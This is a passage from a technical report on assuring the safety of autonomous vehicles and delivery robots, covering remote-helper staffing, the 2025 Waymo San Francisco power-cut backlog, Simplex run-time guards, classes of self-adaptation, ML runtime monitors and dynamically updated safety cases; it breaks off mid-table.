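Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature. Systems not yet in service showed more of the nine features than those already in use, although the sample was not representative. Kopeikin (2024) later applied the full method, STPA-Teaming, to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but the method's inventor carried out the new analysis, and a second analysis of any system tends to find something the first one missed.

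### Messages between partners

A team can also fail because one partner misreads or ignores a message. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) presents a method for finding such failures during design. The method models the person and the machine as two linked loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which may run at different speeds.

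Analysts draw the human's and the machine's activities in parallel lanes and mark every point where information crosses from one to the other. They check each crossing against a general list of failures, adapted to the application. Then they trace the causes of each failure upstream and its effects downstream.

The list includes questions about human intent, such as whether the person uses the machine's output as the designer intended, misuses it or ignores it. Its questions about the machine's behaviour cover accuracy and bias, whether the machine gives the same output for the same input, how strongly it reacts to small changes, how it handles uncertainty, and how it performs near the edge of its design domain.

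The worked example is an imaginary AI system that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore it, or may accept it without understanding it. The delivery robots could cause the same problem. If a robot proposes a route around a parked van and the line on the helper's screen jumps from side to side as pedestrians pass, a busy helper may click "accept" just to make it stop. Engineers could hold the proposed route steady for a few seconds, or disable the "accept" button until the route settles.

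Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for the tracing step, and their example is only an illustration. The method gives a design team good questions to ask, but there is no evidence yet that teams who use it have fewer accidents.

### One thousand robots in a power cut

Neither method calculates how many people a control room needs. For change (e), in which each remote helper must serve more robots, the starting point is a simple formula:

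average number of busy helpers = calls per hour × hours per call

If each of the 1,000 robots calls once every two hours and each call takes 30 seconds, the fleet makes 500 calls an hour and keeps about 4.2 helpers busy. With ten robots per helper, the company has 100 helpers, and about 96 are free at any moment. A manager who sees this could reasonably decide to give each helper thirty robots, which would reduce the number of helpers to 33.

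Then a citywide power cut puts out the traffic lights, and each robot needs help every five minutes. The fleet now makes 12,000 calls an hour, enough to occupy 100 helpers. The table shows what happens with fewer helpers, assuming that ordinary calls arrive at random and that the power cut lasts long enough for the queue to settle.

| Helpers on duty | Ordinary day | Average wait in the power cut | Robots at a standstill in the power cut |
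|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Helpers answer about 95% of calls within 30 seconds | 78 minutes | About 950 |
| 33 | Almost no waiting | 10 minutes | About 700 |
| 100 | Almost no waiting | A few seconds | About 115 |

Waiting times with 33 helpers and with 100 look the same on an ordinary day. They differ only when a single event makes many robots call for help at once.

The company may not need to employ 100 helpers. It could send the robots home as soon as calls surge, or make them wait on the pavement rather than at the kerb. But it has to design and test such measures before the power fails.

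### San Francisco, December 2025

Something similar happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and was only then adapting them to the size of its fleet.

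In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) states that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 pm and that it suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer.

SFCTA, the county transport authority, wrote after a hearing in March 2026 that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure seems to count stops rather than cars. Waymo also points out that not all of the stops happened at dark signals. The two accounts agree more closely on how many cars people had to retrieve. Waymo says the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, which leaves at most 63 stops where it did not, and SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals.

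Where the cars stopped matters more than how often they did. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's hotline for first responders, which was the backup for an overloaded control room, was overloaded too. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

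In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for Waymo's 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). If each confirmation took 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle 8,400 an hour. If all 829 cars had been in the area together and each had asked for confirmation every five minutes, they would have made about 9,900 requests an hour. The confirmation time and request rate come from the robot example, so the calculation shows only that such a surge could overwhelm the staff. Outsiders cannot make a much better estimate, because all seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

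Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others. An agent who handles one car at a time may be unable to free it until somebody moves the car in front, so the simple calculation can underestimate the queue.

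Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there need fewer confirmations. This reduces the agents' workload but leaves more decisions at dark junctions to the software. The safety case needs evidence for this new behaviour.

### Expectations that outlast an update

People learn how a machine behaves by working with it. In Monkhouse's model of driving, a person compares what they perceive with what they expect and gives the task more conscious attention when the difference becomes too large. An update can change the machine's behaviour overnight while the person's expectations stay the same. Monkhouse notes that ISO 21448 recognises "divergent human expectation" as a possible cause of hazardous behaviour.

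Uber's changes after the Tempe crash show how an update can shift work between the operator and the car. The company gradually stopped suppressing emergency braking and left Volvo's own emergency braking active during automated driving. An operator used to the old version would have learned that hard braking was their job, and with the new version might start to swerve just as the car brakes. The new design is much safer overall, but operators need retraining to work with it.

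Remote helpers can develop outdated habits too. Suppose the robots ask 500 times an hour whether a crossing is clear, and the right answer is "no" in ten cases. Change (c), the new perception model, then lets the robots resolve three quarters of the 490 easy cases themselves. About 132 calls an hour remain, including the ten. The share of calls that need a "no" has risen from one in 50 to about one in 13, but after months of clicking "yes", the helpers may keep doing so out of habit.

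The company would see 73% fewer calls and might cut staff again. It could check for the habit by mixing in staged calls with known answers before and after the update and comparing error rates. Passers-by are harder to test or retrain, and pedestrians who have learned that the robots always give way will not find out about a change from the release notes.

### "A human can intervene, so the residual risk is acceptable"

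This argument assumes that somebody notices the problem, has enough time, is free to deal with it and makes the right decision, and that the remaining risk is low enough.

The evidence from Tempe counts heavily against relying on people to notice when automation fails. The NTSB concludes from the research that humans are very poor at this kind of monitoring. Companies can use cameras to monitor the person supervising the machine, but Uber already had them, and they made little difference because managers rarely looked at the recordings. A better solution is for the machine to call for help, so that nobody has to watch it. However, this works only for problems the machine detects, so a robot that mistakes a red kerb for flat pavement would not call.

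It is easier to give people time to intervene with a delivery robot than with a car. Uber's software stopped suppressing the brakes only 0.2 seconds before impact. A robot travelling at 7 mph can stop in less than two metres and wait for help, which solves the problem of too little time unless the robot is on a crossing or in the path of an ambulance.

The events in San Francisco showed that human helpers may not be available when many vehicles need them at once. Operators can fairly say that such surges are rare and that they can now detect them sooner, but earlier detection helps only if the response doesn't depend on the same overloaded helpers. The fleet therefore needs a way to clear the streets largely by itself.

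A helper can be wrong even when free and unhurried. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes. Without the agent's answer, the car might have stayed stopped.

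All seven companies assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office points out that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. Delay seems an unlikely cause, since the agent was in Michigan and the car was stationary. The average one-way delays that companies reported, from 0.1 to at least 0.3 seconds, matter much more when someone is steering remotely, because a robot at 7 mph travels almost a metre in 0.3 seconds.

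Cross-checking by the vehicle has a more basic weakness, because the vehicle asks for help when it is unsure, and so its judgement is least reliable in the cases where it would have to overrule the helper. A company could require a second helper to confirm any answer that lets a robot proceed past a possible danger. This would catch slips, but the same poor video could mislead both helpers, and the second check would add to the workload during a surge.

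A human safeguard can be weak even when people perform well at each step. If they have an independent 95% chance of meeting each of four conditions (noticing in time, having long enough to respond, being free to act and deciding correctly), the intervention succeeds only 81% of the time. In ISO 26262's terms, such a hazard is difficult to control.

Risk depends both on how often hazardous situations arise and on how often people fail to resolve them. Suppose an update makes these situations ten times rarer, but complacency raises the share that people fail to resolve from 10% to 40%. The risk still falls by 60%, so a system can become safer even if the people overseeing it become less attentive. But the company has to measure both rates again after the update. If it combines the new hazard rate with the old failure rate for its staff, it will wrongly report a 90% reduction.

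## Guards that act during operation, and four classes of self-adaptation

A run-time guard is a separate, simpler mechanism that monitors a system in operation and overrides or stops it before it crosses a limit. A guard built into each robot has no queue of calls, unlike a remote helper, and can respond within a fraction of a second.

In May 2016 a student pilot fainted during a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was still shouting over the radio when an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). The system only had to predict that the aircraft was about to hit the ground and then carry out one manoeuvre, without diagnosing the pilot.

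### A complex controller and a simple one

Engineers call the most common design for such a guard the Simplex architecture. On a delivery robot it would have four parts:

- The complex controller does the job. It includes the learned perception model and the route planner, which engineers can test but cannot fully verify.
- The trusted controller does very little, such as braking in a straight line until the robot stops, so engineers can verify it thoroughly.
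- The monitor measures what matters for the hazard, here the robot's speed and its distance from the kerb edge.
- The switching rule decides, many times a second, which controller drives.

In each cycle, the complex controller proposes a command. The robot carries out the command if the trusted controller could still prevent an accident afterwards. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the Simplex architecture was originally designed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating control software while a system was running. It suits changing products because the safety argument relies mainly on the simple parts. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the guard again each time they change the complex controller. The company could therefore install a new perception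 model, change (c), without revising the safety argument for the guard, provided the guard doesn't use that model. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a guard.

In the traditional design, the trusted controller keeps control once it has taken over, so every intervention would end a delivery. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the guard hand control back when doing so is safe, and that the system use the incident to retrain its neural controller during operation. The paper's examples include a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

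### When the robot must start to brake

A guard has to act while the system is in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the trusted controller can keep it within the limits from then on. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish allowed states from safe ones with the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver could stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to make sure the guard acts early enough, which is to allow a margin for how far the system can move between two checks.

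Suppose a robot is heading straight for the kerb edge at speed v, and the edge is a distance D away. With deceleration a, the stopping distance is again v²/2a plus whatever the robot covers during the delay. Here the delay has two parts, because the guard checks only every T seconds and the brakes take another t seconds to engage. The guard must therefore intervene when

D ≤ v(T + t) + v²/2a

If the complex controller could speed up between checks, v has to be the highest speed it could reach.

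With T and t both at 0.1 seconds, a robot at 7 mph (3.1 metres per second) travels 0.6 metres before it starts braking. It then needs another 1.6 metres to stop with new pads on a dry surface, so an engineer might set the guard to act at 2.3 metres. The table shows how that fixed threshold performs when the brakes are worn or the pavement is wet, assuming a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² in the wet.

| Condition | Deceleration | Distance at which the guard must act | Worst-case speed at the kerb edge with a 2.3-metre threshold |
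|---|---|---|---|
| New pads, dry surface | 3 m/s² | 2.3 m | 0 (stops in time) |
| Worn pads, dry surface | 2 m/s² | 3.1 m | 3.9 mph |
| New pads, wet surface | 1.5 m/s² | 3.9 m | 4.9 mph |

In the last two rows, the guard measures the distance correctly and acts exactly when its settings require, but the robot still rolls into the road. The guard's guarantee came from a model of the robot, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a guarantee is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

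The company could always assume the worst-case deceleration of 1.5 m/s². A robot approaching an edge 2 metres away would then have to slow to 4.8 mph even on a dry day with new pads, when 6.5 mph would be safe. Alternatively, the guard could use the deceleration available at the moment. Schneider and colleagues recommend assessing this capability, including the effects of both wear and weather, to avoid permanent worst-case assumptions. The trend over recent stops shows how worn the pads are, but it is little help in predicting whether there are wet leaves around the next corner.

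Guarding against moving obstacles takes more than one formula. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a guard that calculates every position a vehicle could reach in the near future and switches if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or with positions that another vehicle could reach. Checking conditions that engineers worked out in advance takes much less computing power, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the guarantees from these conditions depend on the accuracy of the underlying mathematics.

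A guard that adjusts its threshold to the weather is also a self-adaptive system, so its engineers have to show that the adjustments are safe, as they would for any other part of the robot that changes itself.

### Four classes, one water heater

Diemert and Weber classify adaptations by their effect on safety-critical functions and by when somebody, or something, establishes that they are safe.

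| Class | When it applies | What the engineers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0: non-interference | The adaptation does not affect safety-critical functions | It cannot interfere with those functions |
| Type I: static assurance | It affects them, but engineers have defined every option before release and shown it to be safe throughout the design domain | The system applies only those options, each is safe throughout the domain, and the changeover is safe |
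| Type II: constrained assurance | Engineers have defined every option before release, but each is safe only under certain conditions | The same as for Type I within those conditions; also, during operation, that the conditions hold and that violations are either handled safely or acceptably unlikely |
| Type III: dynamic assurance | The system generates options during operation and judges them itself | The judging procedure is suitable despite its limits, the system rejects options it judges unsafe, and it responds to warning signs; also, during operation, evidence for each option it adopts |

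The example is a heater that warms flowing water to a chosen temperature. The hazard is water flowing out at above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. A controller sets the heating power using three numbers called gains, which determine how strongly it reacts to the temperature error, the error's build-up over time and the error's rate of change. The managing part of the system adjusts the gains so that the water reaches a new, higher setting in less than 60 seconds. Larger gains generally heat the water faster but can make its temperature overshoot the setting.

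In the Type 0 version, a separate monitor measures the outflow temperature. If it exceeds 90 °C, the monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within 2 seconds. The engineers need to show that the monitor is reliable and that no choice of gains can affect it, but they don't need to show that every choice is good.

The Type I version has no such monitor and chooses among ten sets of gains. Before release, engineers use analysis and simulation to show that none can cause the hazard. An infinite range of gains would also qualify as Type I if the engineers could prove the whole range safe.

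The Type II heater also has ten options, but each is safe only for certain inflow rates and temperatures. It starts with option 1, which is cautious and works for a wide range of water supplies. In a northern town, it might observe for a long time that the incoming water is always fast and below 2 °C. It would then switch to option 9, whose gains are much larger, and record the new conditions in its safety case. Diemert and Weber require each adaptation to tighten the conditions. Read strictly, this rule would prevent the heater from returning to option 1 when the water warms in spring. Presumably they would count that return as the safe handling of a violated condition, since option 1 is the safer choice by then.

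The Type III heater's controller is a neural network, and the managing part can change the network's weights and structure. Nobody could test every possible network in advance, so the heater tests each candidate in a set of simulated scenarios and adopts it if it passes. The heater then records how long the outflow stays within 5% of the 90 °C limit. If the total exceeds a threshold, such as 60 seconds in an hour, the heater resets the controller.

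Machine learning does not by itself determine the class. A heater that learns which of ten proven settings works best in a particular house is still Type I, because a poor choice reduces comfort or efficiency but not safety.

Diemert and Weber acknowledge that they have illustrated the classes only with this heater and would probably recommend the separate monitor for a real one. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) makes the classification a step in an extended version of STPA, and specifies that the classification assumes the adaptive system is operating normally. A Type I label therefore does not cover a memory fault that applies an eleventh, untested set of gains, and the engineers have to rule that out separately.

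### The robot that retunes itself

Change (d), in which a robot retunes its own controller, could belong to any of the four classes, depending on how the company designs the retuning. Suppose the controller's settings determine how late and how hard the robot brakes, and how sharply it steers.

To justify Type 0, the company would need guards against every hazard that the settings can affect, and would have to show that the settings cannot weaken any of those guards. A guard meant to stop the robot at the kerb whatever the settings are is not enough. Sharp steering can make the robot swerve into a pedestrian, which a kerb guard does not prevent. Late, hard braking also wears the brake pads faster, and the guard uses the same pads, so the settings can weaken it even if the two pieces of software are not connected.

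Type I is more realistic. The company could test ten settings on worn pads, wet surfaces and steep streets, and let each robot choose among them. Adding an eleventh setting that was safe only on dry pavements would make this Type II, and the robot would have to detect rain and switch back to one of the original ten before the surface became slippery. The adjustable kerb guard is also Type II if it chooses among stored values for deceleration, because each value is safe only while the brakes and the surface can achieve that deceleration.

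Under Type III, each robot might invent new settings overnight and adopt them if they pass 300 randomly chosen simulations. Settings that fail in 1% of situations would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing all 300. If each of the 1,000 robots tested one set of settings this faulty, about 49 robots would adopt theirs. The simulator can also become outdated. If a robot's brakes have worn but the simulator still models new ones, settings that brake too late would pass. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) lists this problem, which it calls model drift, among the sources of uncertainty.

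For a delivery robot, the extra performance from Type III doesn't seem to justify this uncertainty. Ten well-tested settings would probably provide most of the benefit.

### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A Type II adaptation is only as safe as the robot's ability to notice that its conditions no longer hold. The same is true of any guard that relies on learned perception. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of monitor in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*:

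- A design-domain monitor checks whether the system is where its designers intended it to be, for example by comparing position or weather with written limits.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input differs statistically from the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of error in the model's internal values or its output.

They tested one monitor of each kind on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The design-domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with the limits of a normal approach. The out-of-distribution monitor measured four properties of each image, including brightness and colour saturation, and rejected images with extreme values. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways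 that the model had not seen.

| Monitors in use | Wrong results that got through | Correct results that the monitors rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% of images | 0% |
| Design domain | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Out of distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Out of model scope | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors halved the number of undetected errors, but mostly by rejecting about 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have reduced undetected errors to about 12% of all images. Among the images the monitors accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Dario and colleagues used simple monitors to illustrate the categories, and they judged the model by a strict standard of accuracy, so better results are surely possible. They conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

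The tests also included deliberately damaged images. With the strongest random noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images, and the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the model was wrong on 39%, and the monitor missed most of those errors.

All three kinds of monitor could miss a red kerb. The design-domain monitor would not raise an alarm, because the street is on the approved map and the weather is fine. A thin red strip hardly changes an image's average colour, so a monitor that checks the average could miss it too. The network's internal values might be unusual, or they might resemble those for a flat pavement, in which case the robot would carry on.

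### Estimating the risk of the moment

A robot can't judge how much danger it is in from an alarm alone, because a dirty camera matters much more beside a busy road than on a wide, empty path. Schneider and colleagues therefore want systems to estimate the risk of the current situation as well as their own capabilities. Their SINADRA framework uses a network of linked probabilities to account for road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and the behaviour of others. A robot could then keep operating with a minor fault where the risk is low, whereas a fixed worst-case rule would stop it.

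Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) present a simpler calculation in *ReSonAte*. They start from a bow-tie diagram, which shows how a threat can lead to loss of control and then to an accident, with barriers along the way that may stop it. In simplified form, the calculation for one threat is:

accident rate = threat rate × P(first barrier fails) × P(second barrier fails)

The probabilities change with the conditions. In the simulated car, the first barrier was a learned driving controller that depended on clear camera images. The second was automatic emergency braking, which became less effective in rain and stopped working if the radar failed.

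Suppose, using made-up figures, that a robot meets an obstacle twice an hour. In good conditions, its main controller fails to avoid 1% of obstacles and emergency braking fails in 2% of those cases, which gives one collision every 2,500 hours. With a smeared lens and heavy rain, the failure rates might rise to 5% and 10%, which gives one collision every 100 hours. The robot could stop or slow down once the estimated collision rate passed a set limit.

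Each calculation took 0.3 milliseconds on average on a powerful desktop computer. Across 600 simulated runs, Hartsell and colleagues found a strong correlation between the estimated risk and actual collisions. This suggests that the method can distinguish dangerous moments from safe ones, but it doesn't establish that the estimated rates are right. The formula assumes that the barriers have no common cause of failure. If every failure of the first barrier came with a failure of the second, for example because mud covered the robot's camera and radar together, the rate in bad conditions would be one collision in ten hours, ten times the estimate.

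Schneider and colleagues recommend keeping a simple, conventionally engineered guard as the last line of defence, because risk estimates may depend on AI models that engineers cannot assure to the same standard.

### The Safety Shell experiments

A guard that can only brake will often stop a vehicle that could have continued safely. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a design for automated cars that uses two or more channels, each a driving system with its own perception and route planning. A component called the arbiter checks every channel's planned route against every channel's picture of the surroundings, and chooses which channel drives.

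The arbiter calculates the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car can follow its current plan before immediate emergency braking becomes the only way to avoid unreasonable risk. This is the braking threshold from the kerb example, expressed in seconds. If there is plenty of time, the arbiter lets the current channel correct itself. As time runs short, it switches to another channel with a safe route. It applies the emergency brakes only if no channel has a safe route and 0.4 seconds or less remain.

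In one simulation, the first channel placed a pedestrian too far from the road, while the second detected that the pedestrian was about to cross. With 1.6 seconds left, the arbiter kept the first channel. A tenth of a second later, the first channel had not corrected its error, so the arbiter switched to the second and the car continued safely.

The researchers compared several designs at speeds of 8 to 25 metres per second (18 to 56 mph). The simple guard in the table has separate perception but can only brake. The fourth column covers a design with three perception systems and a single route planner. Each cell gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, followed by the share that reached the destination in reasonable time.

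| Flaw | No guard | Simple guard | Three perception systems, one planner | Safety Shell, two channels | Safety Shell, three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First channel misses an object | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| First and second channels miss the same object | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 50% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| First and second channels plan a dangerous route | 100% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 100% |

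The Safety Shell outperformed the simple guard mostly in completing journeys. When the second channel reported a pedestrian who wasn't there, the simple guard braked at 8 m/s² and never reached the destination, while the Safety Shell barely slowed down and always reached it.

The second row matters most for safety. When both channels missed the same object, the two-channel Safety Shell crashed every time, as did the car with no guard. The three-channel version avoided every crash because the researchers had left its third channel free of the flaw, which nobody can count on in a real car. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different two channels are or how far their unknown flaws overlap. They also warn against generalising from ten kinds of test to all traffic, and they exclude brake and steering failures from the design's scope.

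Three channels trained on pictures of grey kerbs could all miss a red one. The company would gain more from one sensor that detects kerbs differently, such as a downward-pointing laser that measures the drop to the road.

### Hazards without a sensor, stops without a safe place

The laser guard would work on a kerb of any colour, but it would fail at a dropped kerb, where the pavement slopes down to road level and there is no drop to measure. Robots cross the road at these places. The company could add a map of dropped kerbs, but would have to keep it up to date.

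Other hazards are even harder to measure. A guard can enforce "stay half a metre from the edge", but engineers would struggle to write a rule for "don't frighten a guide dog". Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues note in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that a monitor cannot directly check every property that engineers have verified. Some properties depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, and others take too long to check while the system is moving.

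A guard also needs a safe state to put the system in. Hanselaar and colleagues give the fast lane of a motorway and a railway crossing as places where stopping is not safe enough. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues that a vehicle needs to keep different abilities after different faults, because sometimes it must continue driving in a limited way and sometimes it only has to stop. A robot halfway across a road needs to reach the other side, so its trusted controller would have to steer and watch for traffic for several seconds. That makes it much harder to verify than a controller that only brakes. The company could reduce the problem by having the guard check the radio, battery and sensors before the robot leaves the kerb, but a fault can still occur on the way across.

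Finally, the guard must not fail for the same reason as the system it guards. If the main controller and the guard each miss one kerb in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same kerb about once in a million. If a tenth of the controller's misses have a cause that makes the guard miss the kerb too, both will miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Giving the guard its own processor doesn't prevent these shared misses if both systems use the same camera, and even with separate cameras, mud can cover both.

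An update can remove this independence without changing the guard's code. For instance, programmers might send the laser's readings through the new perception software to save a cable or filter out noise, and a flaw in that software could then disable both layers. The company can test for this after each update by switching off the perception software and driving a robot with worn pads towards a kerb on a wet test track.

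## Safety cases that are updated while the system is in use

A run-time guard changes what a robot does, while a dynamic safety case is an argument for the robot's safety that the company revises while the fleet is in use. If the guards in one district begin to brake three times as often as they did in tests, every robot may still stop in time, and no passer-by would notice a problem. But the company's argument may depend on the claim that the main controller normally keeps the robots away from the kerb edge and that the guard is only a backup. The extra braking puts that claim in doubt, so the company revises the argument.

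A revision can change the evidence, the confidence in a claim or the structure of the argument. After change (c), the new perception model, the company updates the evidence by replacing the old detection tests with new ones. A year without a collision can raise its confidence that the robots avoid pedestrians, without changing the claim or the reasons for it. When a city paints its kerbs red, the engineers have to change the structure by adding a claim about painted kerbs, with its own tests.

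Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, call for "live" safety cases that link directly to test reports and field data, so that they always refer to the latest version. Software would also identify which claims a change affects. Software can fetch results and recalculate confidence without a person, and would have to do so for a robot with Type III adaptation, which judges its own new settings. Changing the structure of the safety case usually takes a person who understands what went wrong.

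### A street market on the delivery route

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity tied to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses a set threshold, the claim is in doubt. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires makers to use such indicators. Wagner and Carlan distinguish indicators, which detect situations where a claim may be false, from evidence, which supports the claim and which engineers mostly collect beforehand.

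For example, the delivery company may have tested its robots among crowds of up to 20 people per 100 square metres of pavement. Part of its safety case could then look like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robots do not run into pedestrians |
| Assumption | The robots almost never meet crowds denser than those in the tests |
| Indicator | Share of each week's operating time on a street with more than 20 people per 100 m² |
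| Threshold | 1% on any street |
| Breach | A Saturday market opens, and the share on its street rises from almost zero to 6% |
| Immediate action | Route robots around the market |
| Action before they return | Test in denser crowds, then revise the assumption or set a lower speed for crowds |

The breach shows that the assumption is false on that street. The robots may still be safe there, but the company has no evidence that they are. The company also has to measure each street separately, because if the market street accounts for 2% of the fleet's operating time, the fleet-wide figure rises by only about 0.1 percentage points and stays well below the threshold.

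Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a claim can also be false while its indicator is within the threshold. A robot's camera can't see people standing behind other people, so its count levels off as a crowd gets denser, and the indicator is least accurate in the conditions it is meant to detect. The company could check it against a pedestrian counter mounted on a building.

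### From assumptions to monitors

The density assumption was easy to monitor because somebody had written it down. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, describe how to derive monitors from a whole safety argument. Before release, engineers go through every claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and ask what could happen in operation to defeat it. For each answer, they decide what to monitor, how to judge the result and what value should trigger a response. Their example is the object detector of a self-driving car:

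| What could defeat the argument | Monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse than in tests | Pedestrians missed across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the tested rate by 10% |
| Conditions differ from those in the tests | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range of the tests |
| The camera is out of adjustment | Maintenance records | More than six months since calibration |
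| The software is not what engineers assessed | Version number on each vehicle | An unapproved version is running |

Some of these monitors are records rather than sensors. In change (e), each remote helper must serve more robots. If the argument assumes that a helper responds within half a minute, the staff roster is a useful monitor because it shows the change before any response is late.

After a trigger, engineers assess which parts of the argument the problem affects. They may be able to rebut the problem, for instance by showing that a second sensor detected every pedestrian the camera missed. Otherwise they have to restrict the system or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet, and write the restriction into the top level of the safety case. The 10% trigger in the example leaves time for this because the car had exceeded its safety requirement by a wide margin in tests.

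The method gives the company a reason for each monitor, and an inspector can check whether any claim lacks a monitor. It is weaker where the argument leaves out an assumption. If the argument doesn't state that kerbs are grey, the method won't prompt anyone to ask what happens when they aren't. A broad monitor may still help. For example, one that measures colours along the edge of the pavement could flag red kerbs even if its designers were thinking only of wet leaves. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with a simplified example and leave its evaluation in operation to later work.

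### Confidence that rises slowly and falls quickly

Months without a breach should count for something, but a breach should count at once. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a rule with both properties. It divides the opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. With r successes and s failures:

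belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then increased the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data. In operation, the monitor takes ten camera frames at a time and counts a frame as a failure if the detector misses at least half the nearby cones.

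The rule adds a penalty that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of failure. Without it, three failures in ten frames would be added to the earlier counts and lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955. Those failures give a disbelief of 3/12, and if the penalty moved that share of the belief to disbelief, belief would fall to about 0.72. In simulation, belief fell after violations and recovered slowly, and much of the uncertainty remained after a short night drive.

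Because of the penalty, a belief of 0.72 doesn't mean that the detector finds 72% of cones, so the result is useful as an alarm but not as an estimate. The method also assumes that each group of frames is independent of the last. If a van hides the same cones for 30 frames, the rule penalises one event three times. Herd and colleagues plan to model these correlations, and suggest letting uncertainty grow again when evidence gets old.

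A bigger obstacle outside the laboratory is counting the objects the robot misses. The simulator has the position of every cone, but no such record exists for a street, so the company needs an independent check, such as a second sensor or people who review a sample of the video.

### When a safe record hides rising risk

Confidence in one claim does not show how much the risk of an accident has changed. Denney and Pai address this problem in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), a NASA-supported paper concerned with practical drift, the gradual loss of safety margins through small compromises that seem harmless because no accident follows. For example, a company might decide in March to let its robots brake slightly later to save time, and then relax another limit in June.

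Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by following the centre line. If paint or weather hides the line, a safeguard should disengage the vision system. The operator delays this safeguard so that aircraft can clear the runway sooner. The illustrative figures combine the earlier data with ten taxi operations after the change:

| | Before | After ten operations |
|---|---|---|
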